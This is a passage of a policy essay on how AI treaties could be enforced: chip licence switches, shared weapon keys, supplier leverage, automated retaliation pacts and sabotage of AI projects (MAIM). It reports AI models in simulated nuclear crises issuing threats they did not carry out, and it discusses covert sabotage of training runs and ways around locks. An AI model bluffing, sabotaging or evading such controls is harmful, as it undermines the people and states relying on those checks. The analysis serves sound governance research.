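Losing access to one model is also a smaller loss than losing a chip's licence. Anthropic's customers could switch to another model, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. A chip without a licence can't run any model, whoever made it. The American order would not have interrupted A's secret training run, because A was training its own model on its own chips.

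Either switch can cut off the wrong users, but for different reasons. Anthropic knew which model it had to block but not which users were foreign. A chip licence identifies the hardware, so the key holder can cut off one data centre without checking users' nationalities. But if that data centre rents its chips to customers in 50 countries, they all lose access.

The shutdown alarmed governments that use American AI. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British MP Al Carns, who complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and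 Singapore. The European Commission said that such restrictions must "not be discriminatory", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Europe can't easily act on these calls. Nolan cites an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that building more data centres in Europe would not be enough, because Washington could still cut off American services that ran in them. The Council wants Europe to develop its own advanced models as well.

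The order may also have weakened American efforts to keep other countries away from Chinese AI. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, argues that governments will be reluctant to give up Chinese models when they could lose access to American ones overnight. A chip lock with a single key holder would give them a similar reason to buy chips elsewhere. They would have less reason if they also held a key and any one key holder's signature was enough to keep their chips running, but then the enforcer couldn't stop those chips either.

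## Shared control of weapons

Keys like those that control whether a chip runs could also control whether a missile arms. If A's missiles needed the enforcer's signature to arm, the enforcer could withhold it in response to A's secret training run.

Such a key could let the enforcer block A's weapons, disable them for good, or order their use. If the enforcer can only block them, A can use them again as soon as the enforcer lifts the block. The power to disable lets it destroy part of A's arsenal, and the power to order use gives it an armed force of its own. The enforcer needs only a lock to block a weapon, but to order its use it needs crews who will obey it or missiles that launch on its signal. Governments have shared the power to block for more than sixty years. They have rarely shared the power to disable, and have never let another party order use on its own.

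### Two keys for the Thor missiles

The oldest method of sharing is the dual key, in which two parties must both act before anyone can use a weapon. Britain and the United States adopted it in February 1958 for 60 American Thor missiles based in England. Each missile carried a warhead nearly a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. British crews operated the missiles, but an American law, the McMahon Act, required the United States to keep control of the warheads, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*.

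*The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes how launch orders went to each squadron through two separate chains of command. A British officer's key started the launch sequence, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Either government could therefore prevent a launch, and neither was supposed to be able to launch alone. The British government also wanted to be seen to have control, because it was under attack from the Labour opposition and anti-nuclear protesters. During the negotiations it asked for a clause that would "at least appear to give the UK some physical control" over later missiles on American bases.

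The pressure to launch quickly soon weakened American control. The original plan was to store the warheads separately, which meant a missile would take 24 to 57 hours to prepare. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to keep the warheads on the missiles, ready to launch in 15 minutes. The American secretary of state had been warned that the "only real control" would then be possession of one of the firing keys.

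Even the keys were not fully reliable. In 1960 a British officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway, and engineers corrected the fault in all the missiles. Twigge and Scott think British crews might have been able to arm the missiles without American consent. They consider it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have launched over a British refusal, because only one American took part in each launch. The British had the stronger veto because they had more people at the missile. An AI that held a key to A's missiles but had nobody on the base would be in a weaker position than that one American.

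### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without a code. In a talk, Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the locks' history from public and declassified documents, listed allies among the users a PAL should stop, along with enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, and said allies were the original motivation. Around 1960, Americans inspecting NATO bases found a foreign pilot sitting in an aircraft loaded with live American nuclear bombs. The only sign of American control was one young sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot tried to take off without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist on the tour, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

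President Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962, in The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. stopping one deranged person from using a weapon
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or battle
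4. making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it

Wiesner thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. He said it could not fully achieve the fourth aim without further development, such as a mechanism to destroy the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. A treaty-enforcing AI would face a harder version of this problem, because the state it was trying to restrain would already have the weapons.

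Kennedy chose the broadest of Wiesner's five options, which covered all nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether for allied or American forces. The narrowest option covered only the warheads of Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft kept ready for immediate take-off. The Thor missiles never received the locks, and Britain retired them in 1963.

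In general terms, an early PAL was a switch inside the weapon that interrupted a circuit needed for arming. The crew entered a number through a connector on the outside, and the right number closed the switch. On some bombs that could not be fitted with the switch, a combination lock covered the socket for an arming plug. Later models accepted up to 12 digits and made the weapon inoperable after too many wrong codes or an attempt to break in. Only a weapons plant could make it usable again. Some models also let the owner's forces disable a weapon deliberately. A government with its own weapons plants, as A presumably would have, could rebuild its warheads without the lock.

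The control a PAL provides depends on who knows its number. Wiesner noted that commanders at any level could hold the number, including the American custodian beside the weapon. If the custodian held it, the weapon would be as ready to fire as before, and central control would hardly improve.

The project to fit locks to nuclear weapons received the highest national priority in March 1963, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, but the locks spread slowly. American commanders resisted them at first, then came to accept them, partly because locked weapons could be dispersed in a crisis without loss of control. In 1974, during a conflict between two NATO members, the American defence secretary learned that many smaller nuclear weapons still had no lock. Fitting the remaining locks took another two years. American bombers and land-based strategic missiles received related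 controls by about 1977.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the air force had set the code for its land-based missiles to eight zeros. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that Blair confused PALs with separate "use control systems", which prevent the launch of a missile rather than the arming of its warhead. But if Blair was right about the code, the air force had made its own lock useless without touching the hardware. A state that resented the enforcer's lock would have a stronger motive than the air force did to look for a similar way around it.

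### NATO sharing and the Multilateral Force

The United States still keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to carry in a war. The bombs would leave American custody only shortly before an approved use, according to TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*. The ally can refuse to fly the mission, and the United States can refuse to release the bomb. The ally's refusal does not bind American aircraft or missiles elsewhere, so the ally cannot prevent a nuclear war by staying out of it.

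In the early 1960s the United States proposed sharing control more widely through a Multilateral Force. The participating NATO countries would jointly own 25 surface ships, each carrying eight nuclear missiles. Each ship would have a crew drawn from several of these countries, so that no country could take it for itself. One aim was to give West Germany a share in nuclear decisions without it having its own bomb. NATO navies tested a mixed crew on an American destroyer, and it worked well enough.

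The plan failed for political reasons. The United States wanted to keep a veto over firing, so its allies would have paid for missiles they could not use without American permission. Giving up the veto would have let other governments start a nuclear war with American-made weapons. France refused to take part, Britain was unenthusiastic, and the Soviet Union objected to any German access to nuclear weapons. President Johnson stopped pressing for the plan at the end of 1964, and it lapsed.

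### Ukraine's warheads, 1991 to 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. An agreement that month required Russia's president to obtain the consent of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan before using the former Soviet arsenal. This gave Ukraine a veto on paper, but Moscow kept the codes and the command system, so Ukraine could not launch the weapons on its soil.

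The warheads still gave Ukraine bargaining power, partly because its engineers had built some of the missiles and might have learned to operate them independently. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for fuel for its power reactors, other compensation, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. No one can know whether the weapons would have prevented these attacks, but governments asked to let an outsider lock their arsenals will remember what happened to Ukraine.

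No great power has let a rival or a neutral party lock its arsenal, which limits what can be concluded from these precedents. The United States locked its own warheads, including many that were already on allied bases, and Moscow kept the codes to an arsenal it had always commanded. Britain's veto over the Thor missiles is the closest case, but Britain was an ally, the missiles were on British soil, and the United States had many other nuclear weapons. Washington later offered PAL designs to other nuclear powers, including the Soviet Union, but each country would have kept its own codes.

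### What an extra key costs

Requiring another key makes a weapon harder to misuse but also harder to use when its owner needs it. Suppose each key holder is available 95 per cent of the time, has a 1 per cent chance of misusing its key in a given year, and fails independently of the others. If each of three keys works with probability *a*, the chance that at least two work is 3*a*² − 2*a*³. The same formula gives the chance that at least two holders misuse their keys, if *a* is the chance that each one does. Country A needs a rule for its nuclear missiles, and country C is neutral.

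| Keys needed | Weapons usable when needed | Misuse in a year |
|---|---|---|
| A's key alone | 95% | 1% |
| A's key and the AI's key | 90.25% | 0.01% |
| Any two of A's, C's and the AI's | 99.3% | 0.03% |

Requiring the AI's key as well as A's makes misuse a hundred times less likely, but it almost doubles the chance that A can't fire, from 5 to 9.75 per cent. This matters more than it would for ordinary equipment faults, because if one AI holds the key to 100 missiles, its failure stops them all at once. If the missiles failed independently, A could expect about 90 of them to work.

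An attacker would also try to cause that failure. Suppose B would gain G from an attack and lose L if A retaliated, and let q be the chance that A's weapons are usable. Attacking pays for B only if

G ÷ L > q ÷ (1 − q).

If only A's key is needed, an attack is worthwhile for B only when its gain is more than 19 times its loss. Requiring the AI's key as well lowers the threshold to about 9.3, which should still be enough to deter B, since few gains would be worth even one retaliatory strike. But if B can jam the AI's messages or bomb its servers, so that the AI's key is available only 10 per cent of the time, the chance that A can retaliate falls to 9.5 per cent. An attack is then worthwhile once B's gain is more than about a tenth of its loss. A state that relies on nuclear weapons to deter an attack would therefore resist this rule even if it fully trusted the AI's judgement.

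The two-of-three rule looks better on both measures than A's key alone, but it creates other problems. A and C can unlock A's missiles even if the AI objects, so the AI can't enforce the treaty without C's help. The AI and C could also unlock the missiles without A, though A's crews would still have to launch them unless the same system sent the launch order.

The calculation also holds only if keys fail for unrelated reasons, which is least likely in a crisis. Sir Kenneth Cross, who commanded Britain's nuclear bombers and Thor missiles, recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 he could reach neither the Air Ministry in London nor the American command that shared control of the missiles. Twigge and Scott report that another senior officer remembered continuous contact with both. If Cross was right, two supposedly separate channels failed at the same time.

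A single cause can also lead both key-holders to misuse the weapons. Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a false warning so convincing that A and the AI both turn their keys. The chance of misuse under the two-key rule then rises from the table's 0.01 per cent to about 0.51 per cent. An AI that received its warnings from A's own radars, or ran on the same model as A's military systems, would add very little protection.

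Locking weapons is also a poor penalty for cheating on an AI treaty. State A loses nothing from a locked missile unless it needs to fire it or threaten to. In the main example of the earlier sections, the expected penalty for a breach must exceed 0.35 to deter A. Suppose an attack on A while its weapons are locked would be a loss of 1 for A, the same as losing the race. Even a lock that never failed would then deter A only if A saw more than a 35 per cent chance of such an attack. The treaty would be deterring cheating by making war more likely, and a mistaken finding could expose an innocent state to attack. Locks are better suited to a treaty meant to prevent the use of the locked weapons.

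### Fighters that need a foreign supplier

Outside parties can also control conventional weapons, even without a coded lock. In March 2025, after Washington abruptly stopped military aid and intelligence for Ukraine, European media asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighter jets it had sold to allies. Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025) describes fears of a switch hidden in the aircraft's millions of lines of code. Belgium's chief of defence said he had no indication that this was possible, and Switzerland's defence ministry said it was not.

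On 18 March the American office that runs the programme said, "There is no kill switch", according to Lockheed Martin's *There Is No Kill Switch*. By then two American allies had said publicly they were reconsidering which fighters they would need, Breaking Defense (2025) reported.

TWZ found no evidence of a switch but argued that the United States doesn't need one. Many of the jet's electronic components are sealed, and owners must send them to designated facilities for repair. An American-controlled computer network manages spare parts and loads each aircraft with files, prepared in the United States, that help the pilot plan a route that avoids detection by enemy air defences. An air force cut off from this support could keep some jets flying for a time by taking parts from others, but they would be much easier to shoot down.

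Withholding parts would take time to have an effect, though perhaps not very long. Even with American support, only 25 per cent of the F-35 fleet could carry out all its missions in the 2025 fiscal year, according to a government audit reported by Scanlon (2026) in *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*. The United States has also used its control of the programme before, when it expelled Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles and withheld jets that Turkey had already paid for.

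Owners can reduce their dependence by negotiating terms in advance. Israel is the only operator with a deal to fly its F-35s outside the American network, install its own software and do its own major maintenance, though it still needs foreign parts. Breaking the software restrictions later might also be possible, but owners would still need replacement parts. The Dutch state secretary for defence said in February 2026 that an F-35 can be "jailbroken" like an iPhone. Business Standard's *Dutch official's 'jailbreak' remark on US F-35 fighter jet sparks fears* notes that his remark doesn't mean anyone has tried.

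An enforcer could use this method to ground the air force of a medium-sized country that buys American jets, but only with the cooperation of the American government and the manufacturers. The method would do little against the United States or China, which build their own fighters and are the states most likely to win an AI race.

### Ukraine's satellite links

Cutting a communications link works much faster than withholding parts. Ukraine controls some of its drones through Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite network. On 13 and 14 October 2026, Ukrainian forces reported that connections were failing when terminals moved faster than about 160 kilometres an hour. The drones could still fly, but those that relied on the link could lose contact with their operators above that speed. Interceptors have to fly fast to catch incoming Russian drones, so some missions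 had to stop. *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that by 24 October the links were again working at speeds above 400 kilometres an hour.

Nobody has publicly established who ordered the limit. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said any limits on Starshield were up to the US military and ultimately the president, according to The Straits Times' *Musk suggests US govt behind any slowdown in Ukraine’s Starshield system*. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, cite sources who support his account, but The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk gave the order himself. President Trump denied responsibility. On 19 October two senior members of Congress, DeLauro and McCollum (2026), asked the Pentagon who had authorized the restrictions and under what authority.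 A month later the question was still open, and Ukraine had reported new disruptions, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown* (2026).

A similar dispute arose over the civilian network. According to Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, three people familiar with the order said Musk ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukrainian officials said the loss of coverage contributed to the failure of an encirclement. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

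If the enforcer had a power like this, each restriction should take effect only with a signed order that all the parties could read. They would then know within minutes whose key had authorized it, but they might not know whether the key holder had acted freely or whether an intruder had stolen the key.

### Drones that refuse to attack

Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to limit autonomous weapons without giving an outsider a veto over each use. The software that controls a drone might become able to distinguish attack from defence, and its makers could train it to refuse to join attacks. A device on the drone's chip would prove to other states that the drone was running this software, and could prevent the owner from replacing the software. Such a drone would be closer to a treaty-following AI than to an enforcer, since it would restrain its own user. A could keep developing AI while assuring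 B that it would not use its advantage to build an invasion force.

Aarne and Petrie call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. The distinction between attack and defence is unclear, because a state might describe a strike on missile launchers in enemy territory as defence. A chip may not even be able to detect whether its drone is carrying parcels or bombs. B's inspectors would also have to check how the chip connects to the rest of the drone without learning too many of A's military secrets.

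The most practical difficulty is that A could replace the chips when a war began. Suppose A has 10,000 of these drones and a trained technician needs an hour to fit an unrestricted chip. With 500 technicians working ten hours a day, A could convert the whole fleet in two days. B would have little time to respond, unless the designers had built the chip in so deeply that replacing it meant rebuilding the drone. A could also arm civilian drones that had never carried the restriction.

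## Mutual automated retaliation compared with a single enforcer

To use any of the powers described so far, an enforcer needs a sensor, an account or a key that A can't take back. An automated retaliation pact has no enforcer. Instead, each party's own systems retaliate against a violator under a rule fixed in advance. For example, A and B might publish a rule that if shared sensors detect a forbidden training run in A, B's systems will halt chip deliveries to A and lift B's own cap on training within the hour. B's government would not vote on the retaliation, and no third party would have power over either bloc.

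The pact still needs evidence that both sides accept. It automates the response to a breach but makes the breach no easier to detect.

### Retaliation in a repeated game

The theory starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep it than if they both break it. The main example from the earlier sections has this form. A bloc that breaches first can expect a payoff of 1.35, and its rival, which starts the race behind, can expect 0.45. The table lists A's payoff first.

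| | B complies | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 1, 1 | 0.45, 1.35 |
| A breaches | 1.35, 0.45 | 0.9, 0.9 |

If the blocs choose only once, each does better by breaching. Now suppose they face the same choice every year, with the table giving the payoffs for each year. Both adopt a trigger strategy, in which each complies until the other breaches and then races for ever. By breaching, A gains 0.35 in the first year and loses 0.1 in every later year. A will therefore comply if it values next year at least 78 per cent as much as this one. If B needs two years to notice the breach, the threshold rises to 88 per cent.

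Racing forever is a drastic response to what might be a faulty sensor. If A values next year 90 per cent as much as this one, five years of racing are enough to deter it from breaking the agreement, and the blocs could then return to compliance.

As with Fearon's gunslingers, the threat is useless if A's first breach leaves B unable to strike back.

### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation is possible even in a single round if each player delegates its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) proves this with a very short program that compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects if they are not.

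Suppose A and B both submit this program. The texts match, so both comply and each gets 1. If B switches to a program that always breaches, the texts no longer match, so A's program races and B gets 0.9. B also loses if it submits a program that complies but is worded differently, because A's program still races and B gets only 0.45. Neither bloc can gain by changing only its own program. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

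The proof assumes that both programs run on a shared computer, that each can read the other's full text, and that both are certain to finish. It also assumes that the program a player submits chooses the player's action, but A could show B a compliant program and run its data centres with another. Signed reports from A's declared chips might expose this, but they would not cover chips A had hidden. In the proof, B's program punishes a breach immediately because it finds the breach in A's code. Under a treaty, B would have to detect the breach from A's conduct, perhaps months later.

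Comparing texts is a crude test in any case. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls the arrangement "highly fragile", because adding an irrelevant comment to one program is enough to end cooperation. Researchers have found two better methods:

- **Proof.** A program searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Two copies might seem bound to wait for each other, but they cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough.
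- **Simulation.** A program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise runs the other program and copies what it does. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, compares this to tit for tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then repeating the opponent's last move.

The small probability in the second method stops two such programs from simulating each other without end, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. It also raises the payoff from cheating. In the example, a bloc that always breached would get 1.35 whenever its rival cooperated outright and 0.9 otherwise, so it would gain if its rival cooperated outright more than about 22 per cent of the time. At 5 per cent, it would get only 0.92 on average.

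Real rivals would see only part of each other's systems. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) modelled programs that have only a belief about their opponent's code. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible. They also point out that mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when both programs are fully readable. If A's program always breaches, B can't do better than breach too, so the blocs still have to agree on which programs to submit.

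The theory does not guarantee a fair agreement either. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents, which is 0.9 in the example. A stronger bloc could therefore insist on programs that let it breach 18 per cent of the time while the other bloc always complied. The stronger bloc would get 1.06 and the weaker one 0.90, and the weaker one still could not gain by refusing.

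### The League of Nations and Italy

A pact also fails if its members won't punish violations. Under Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, founded in 1920, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was treated as having attacked all the others, which had to cut off trade and finance with it immediately. This rule looked automatic, but in 1921 the League's assembly resolved that each member should decide for itself whether a breach had occurred.

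Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member of the League of Nations, on 3 October 1935. The League's Council found Italy in breach of the Covenant four days later, and sanctions began on 18 November. Members stopped selling Italy arms, lending it money and buying its goods. They kept selling it oil, coal and steel, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. According to Hitler's interpreter, Mussolini later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. Italian troops took the Ethiopian capital in May 1936, and the League lifted the sanctions in July.

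The League quickly identified Italy's breach, but its members thought punishing Italy would do them too much harm. Britain and France wanted Italy's help against Germany and feared that an oil embargo would lead to war. The United States, which was not a member, could have sold Italy the oil that others withheld. Even without these complications, each state would have preferred to leave the embargo to others. Suppose the League has 50 members, and a state that joins a full embargo loses 2 units of welfare but adds 0.1 units to every member's welfare by making them all safer. Its participation is worth 5 units to the group but only 0.1 to the state itself, which is less than the 2 it would lose, so it stays out.

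An automated pact would remove this choice at the moment of the breach. If customs and banking systems had imposed a full embargo on 7 October, no government could have held back by doing nothing. But the same governments would have written the rule, and they might have left oil out of it. They could also have ordered their engineers to turn the systems off.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union worried that its leaders might be dead before they could order retaliation. It built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch in that case. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the system as automatic and largely irrevocable, with little chance to override it or de-escalate once triggered.

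Former Soviet officers have described a larger human role. In their accounts, senior officials had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. If this is right, the system automated detection and the transmission of orders but left the decision to people. Outsiders can't verify how much freedom the crew had to refuse, or how the system works today.

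Perimeter is therefore weak evidence that any state has handed retaliation entirely to a machine. Unlike a published pact, it was also a Soviet government secret, so it can't have done much to deter the United States. According to some of the same accounts, it was partly meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would have less reason to fire on an uncertain warning if they knew retaliation would follow anyway.

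### What automation removes and what it adds

Automation makes it harder for a government to go back on a threat. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) cites evidence from Schwartz and Horowitz that automated systems are seen as a form of commitment. A fixed rule also makes the threat explicit. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear systems, found that elites and the public considered explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones. But it suggests that the target can weaken such a threat by publicly declaring that it won't back down. If A made that declaration, both blocs would have committed themselves to a fight.

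This works only if the rule is fixed. An AI that chooses its threats case by case may bluff as people do. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and consistently failed to carry them out. Claude made 34 and acted on them more reliably, but its opponents de-escalated only slightly more often, 29 per cent of the time compared with 27.

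The main danger that automation adds is retaliation for something that didn't happen. People may fail to prevent it even when they have the authority to intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recounts that the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it.

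A longer delay would give people more time to catch mistakes, but also more time to back down after a real breach. If A knows that B's leaders can cancel the response, A can threaten them until they do. Making the response harder to cancel therefore makes the pact more credible, but it also increases the harm a false alarm would do.

Two automated systems can also trigger each other. Suppose B's system wrongly detects a breach and cuts off A's chip supply. A's system may treat the cut-off as a breach by B and retaliate. If each side overestimates its damage by 20 per cent and retaliates to match that estimate, the tenth response is more than six times the original damage. If each response is limited to 80 per cent of the damage, the exchange dies out. The rule should also state that a penalty imposed under the pact is not a breach, although A's system would still have to classify it as a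 penalty.

A state can reduce these risks by automating only the mild steps. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* suggests that a government could commit itself in advance to costly signals of resolve, such as using up ammunition without harming anyone, while still deciding for itself whether to fight.

### Sabotage as the deterrent

If B can respond to a breach only by racing, it may hesitate, because the race could destroy both blocs. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose sabotage instead. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if any state sought sole dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither side can launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

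The responses form an escalation ladder. David Abecassis sets out its steps in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI:

1. covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks on AI facilities
4. wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI

The lower steps give A a chance to back down and let B find out whether a small attack is enough. To keep the arrangement stable, states would discuss which projects they would not tolerate, allow inspections, and avoid shielding their data centres so heavily that rivals saw it as preparation for a breakout. They might also build joint off-switches, like the mutual veto over chips described earlier.

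MAIM differs from an automated pact because governments would still decide when to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja stress that it doesn't rely on retaliation either, and compare it to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. B would attack the project before it succeeded, so MAIM is mainly a form of denial.

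### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that nuclear deterrence relies on conditions that don't hold for AI. A missile launch is clear and visible, but AI progress comes in small steps, some of them possibly in hidden data centres, so a rival state might never find the right moment to attack. They also doubt that a rival would dare to. The United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China could decide that it would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that governments may be too slow to develop the means of sabotage, and that past sabotage of this kind has usually taken place in wartime.

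Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does draw a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without human help. They say that, by most projections, such a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that red lines needn't be exact, since American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the American power grid. But an attacker can easily tell that blacking out a country would be extreme, while a company that automates a little more of its research each month has no such clear sign that it is going too far. Abecassis makes a similar point, and adds that waiting for fully automated research leaves almost no margin for error.

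His more serious objection is that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it. Developers who notice a corrupted training run can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have hit. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. He had not yet seen sabotage stop either side, though he notes that the sample is small.

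The RAND researcher Iskander Rehman and his colleagues raise a related problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that gives in and halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. In the main example, suppose sabotage returns A to the treaty with a payoff of 1, less 0.1 for wasted money, while a run that escapes sabotage is still worth 1.35. Sabotage then has to succeed more than 78 per cent of the time to deter A. If A wastes nothing, sabotage has to be certain to succeed. B could lower the required success rate by threatening something else that A values, but Abecassis warns that this moves MAIM from denial towards punishment, with a higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

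Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that isn't deterred. A would have to spend resources protecting its project, and each attack it ignored would make its intentions clearer. Both effects are plausible, but they help by slowing a race that has already begun, while an agreement requires that A not start one.

Wildeford and Delaney object that nobody may know who carried out an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to this objection, which is that sabotage can ruin a training run whoever carries it out. Anonymous sabotage would still be a poor way to enforce a treaty, because State A would not know which state it had to satisfy to make the attacks stop, and it might blame the wrong one.

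Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, accepting that the risk of escalation rises under an unrestrained race as well as under deterrence. It also warns that each state would need AI systems that strongly favoured it while policing its rivals. Building such systems could encourage power-seeking AI, which a treaty might be trying to prevent.

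Other strategists propose making AI projects less vulnerable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry able to withstand disruption. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These plans reduce the temptation to attack in a crisis, but they would also weaken sabotage as a means of enforcement, because the parties can't rely on attacking data centres after a breach if they have made them safe from attack.

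### Quick retaliation or binding chip rules

Chip locks create the opposite problem, because they can still hold back B after A has escaped them. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie generally prefer agreements that rely on verification and retaliation, even though binding rules look safer because nobody can decide to leave. A cares about how big a lead it can build before B responds.

Suppose B's chips are unlocked, and B notices the breach soon enough to keep A's chance of winning at 55 per cent. In the main example, the breach is then worth 0.99 to A, slightly less than complying. If B must first spend months finding a way to remove its own locks, A's chance might rise to 75 per cent, which would raise the value of the breach to 1.35.

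The unlocked chips also create a risk. Aarne and Petrie warn that if a verification agreement collapsed, both sides could immediately use large numbers of chips for the work they had agreed to avoid, and the resulting race could be faster and more dangerous than one without any treaty. This danger may discourage a breach. If A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, raising the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the value of a breach from 1.08 to 0.96.

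They allow that binding rules would be more stable in one case, where a state could break the limits and gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, before anyone could respond. With almost immediate verification, the state would have to do this within hours, which they did not consider plausible when writing in April 2025. If AI research became fast enough, B's freedom to respond would be worth little, and a lock that prevented the breach would be worth much more.

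The argument for verification also assumes that B will respond to a breach. In the high-risk version of Gan's model described earlier, B would rather keep waiting than join a race with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. Automation could force B to join if A breached, so A might believe the threat and comply. But if A breached anyway, or the sensors were wrong, B's systems would start the race that B most wanted to avoid. A less dangerous response, such as an embargo, would suit an automated pact better.

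Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which locks block a few especially dangerous kinds of training while states verify the rest. They also think an agreement could recover from a minor breach if the offender temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections. An automated pact would need to allow for this, or a small violation would lead to the same response as a large one.

### Ten pacts or five links

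The choice between a pact and an enforcer becomes clearer with more than two states. If each pair of states needs its own pact, *n* states need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pacts, so five states need ten and ten states need 45. A single enforcer needs only one link to each state.

| | Automated retaliation pact | MAIM | Single enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds to decide, longer to take effect | As fast as governments detect, decide and attack | Seconds, if it controls the levers itself |
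| Escalation | One false alarm can start a chain of responses | The target may treat sabotage as an act of war | One penalty, unless the target fights back |
| Weak states | Depend on stronger members acting for them | Can rarely sabotage a great power's project | Can have equal protection, if the levers work on great powers |
| If one system fails | The others still work, but any of them can start a conflict | Other governments can still act | Enforcement may stop everywhere |
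| Links for five powers | 10 | 10 pairs of rivals, with or without treaties | 5 |

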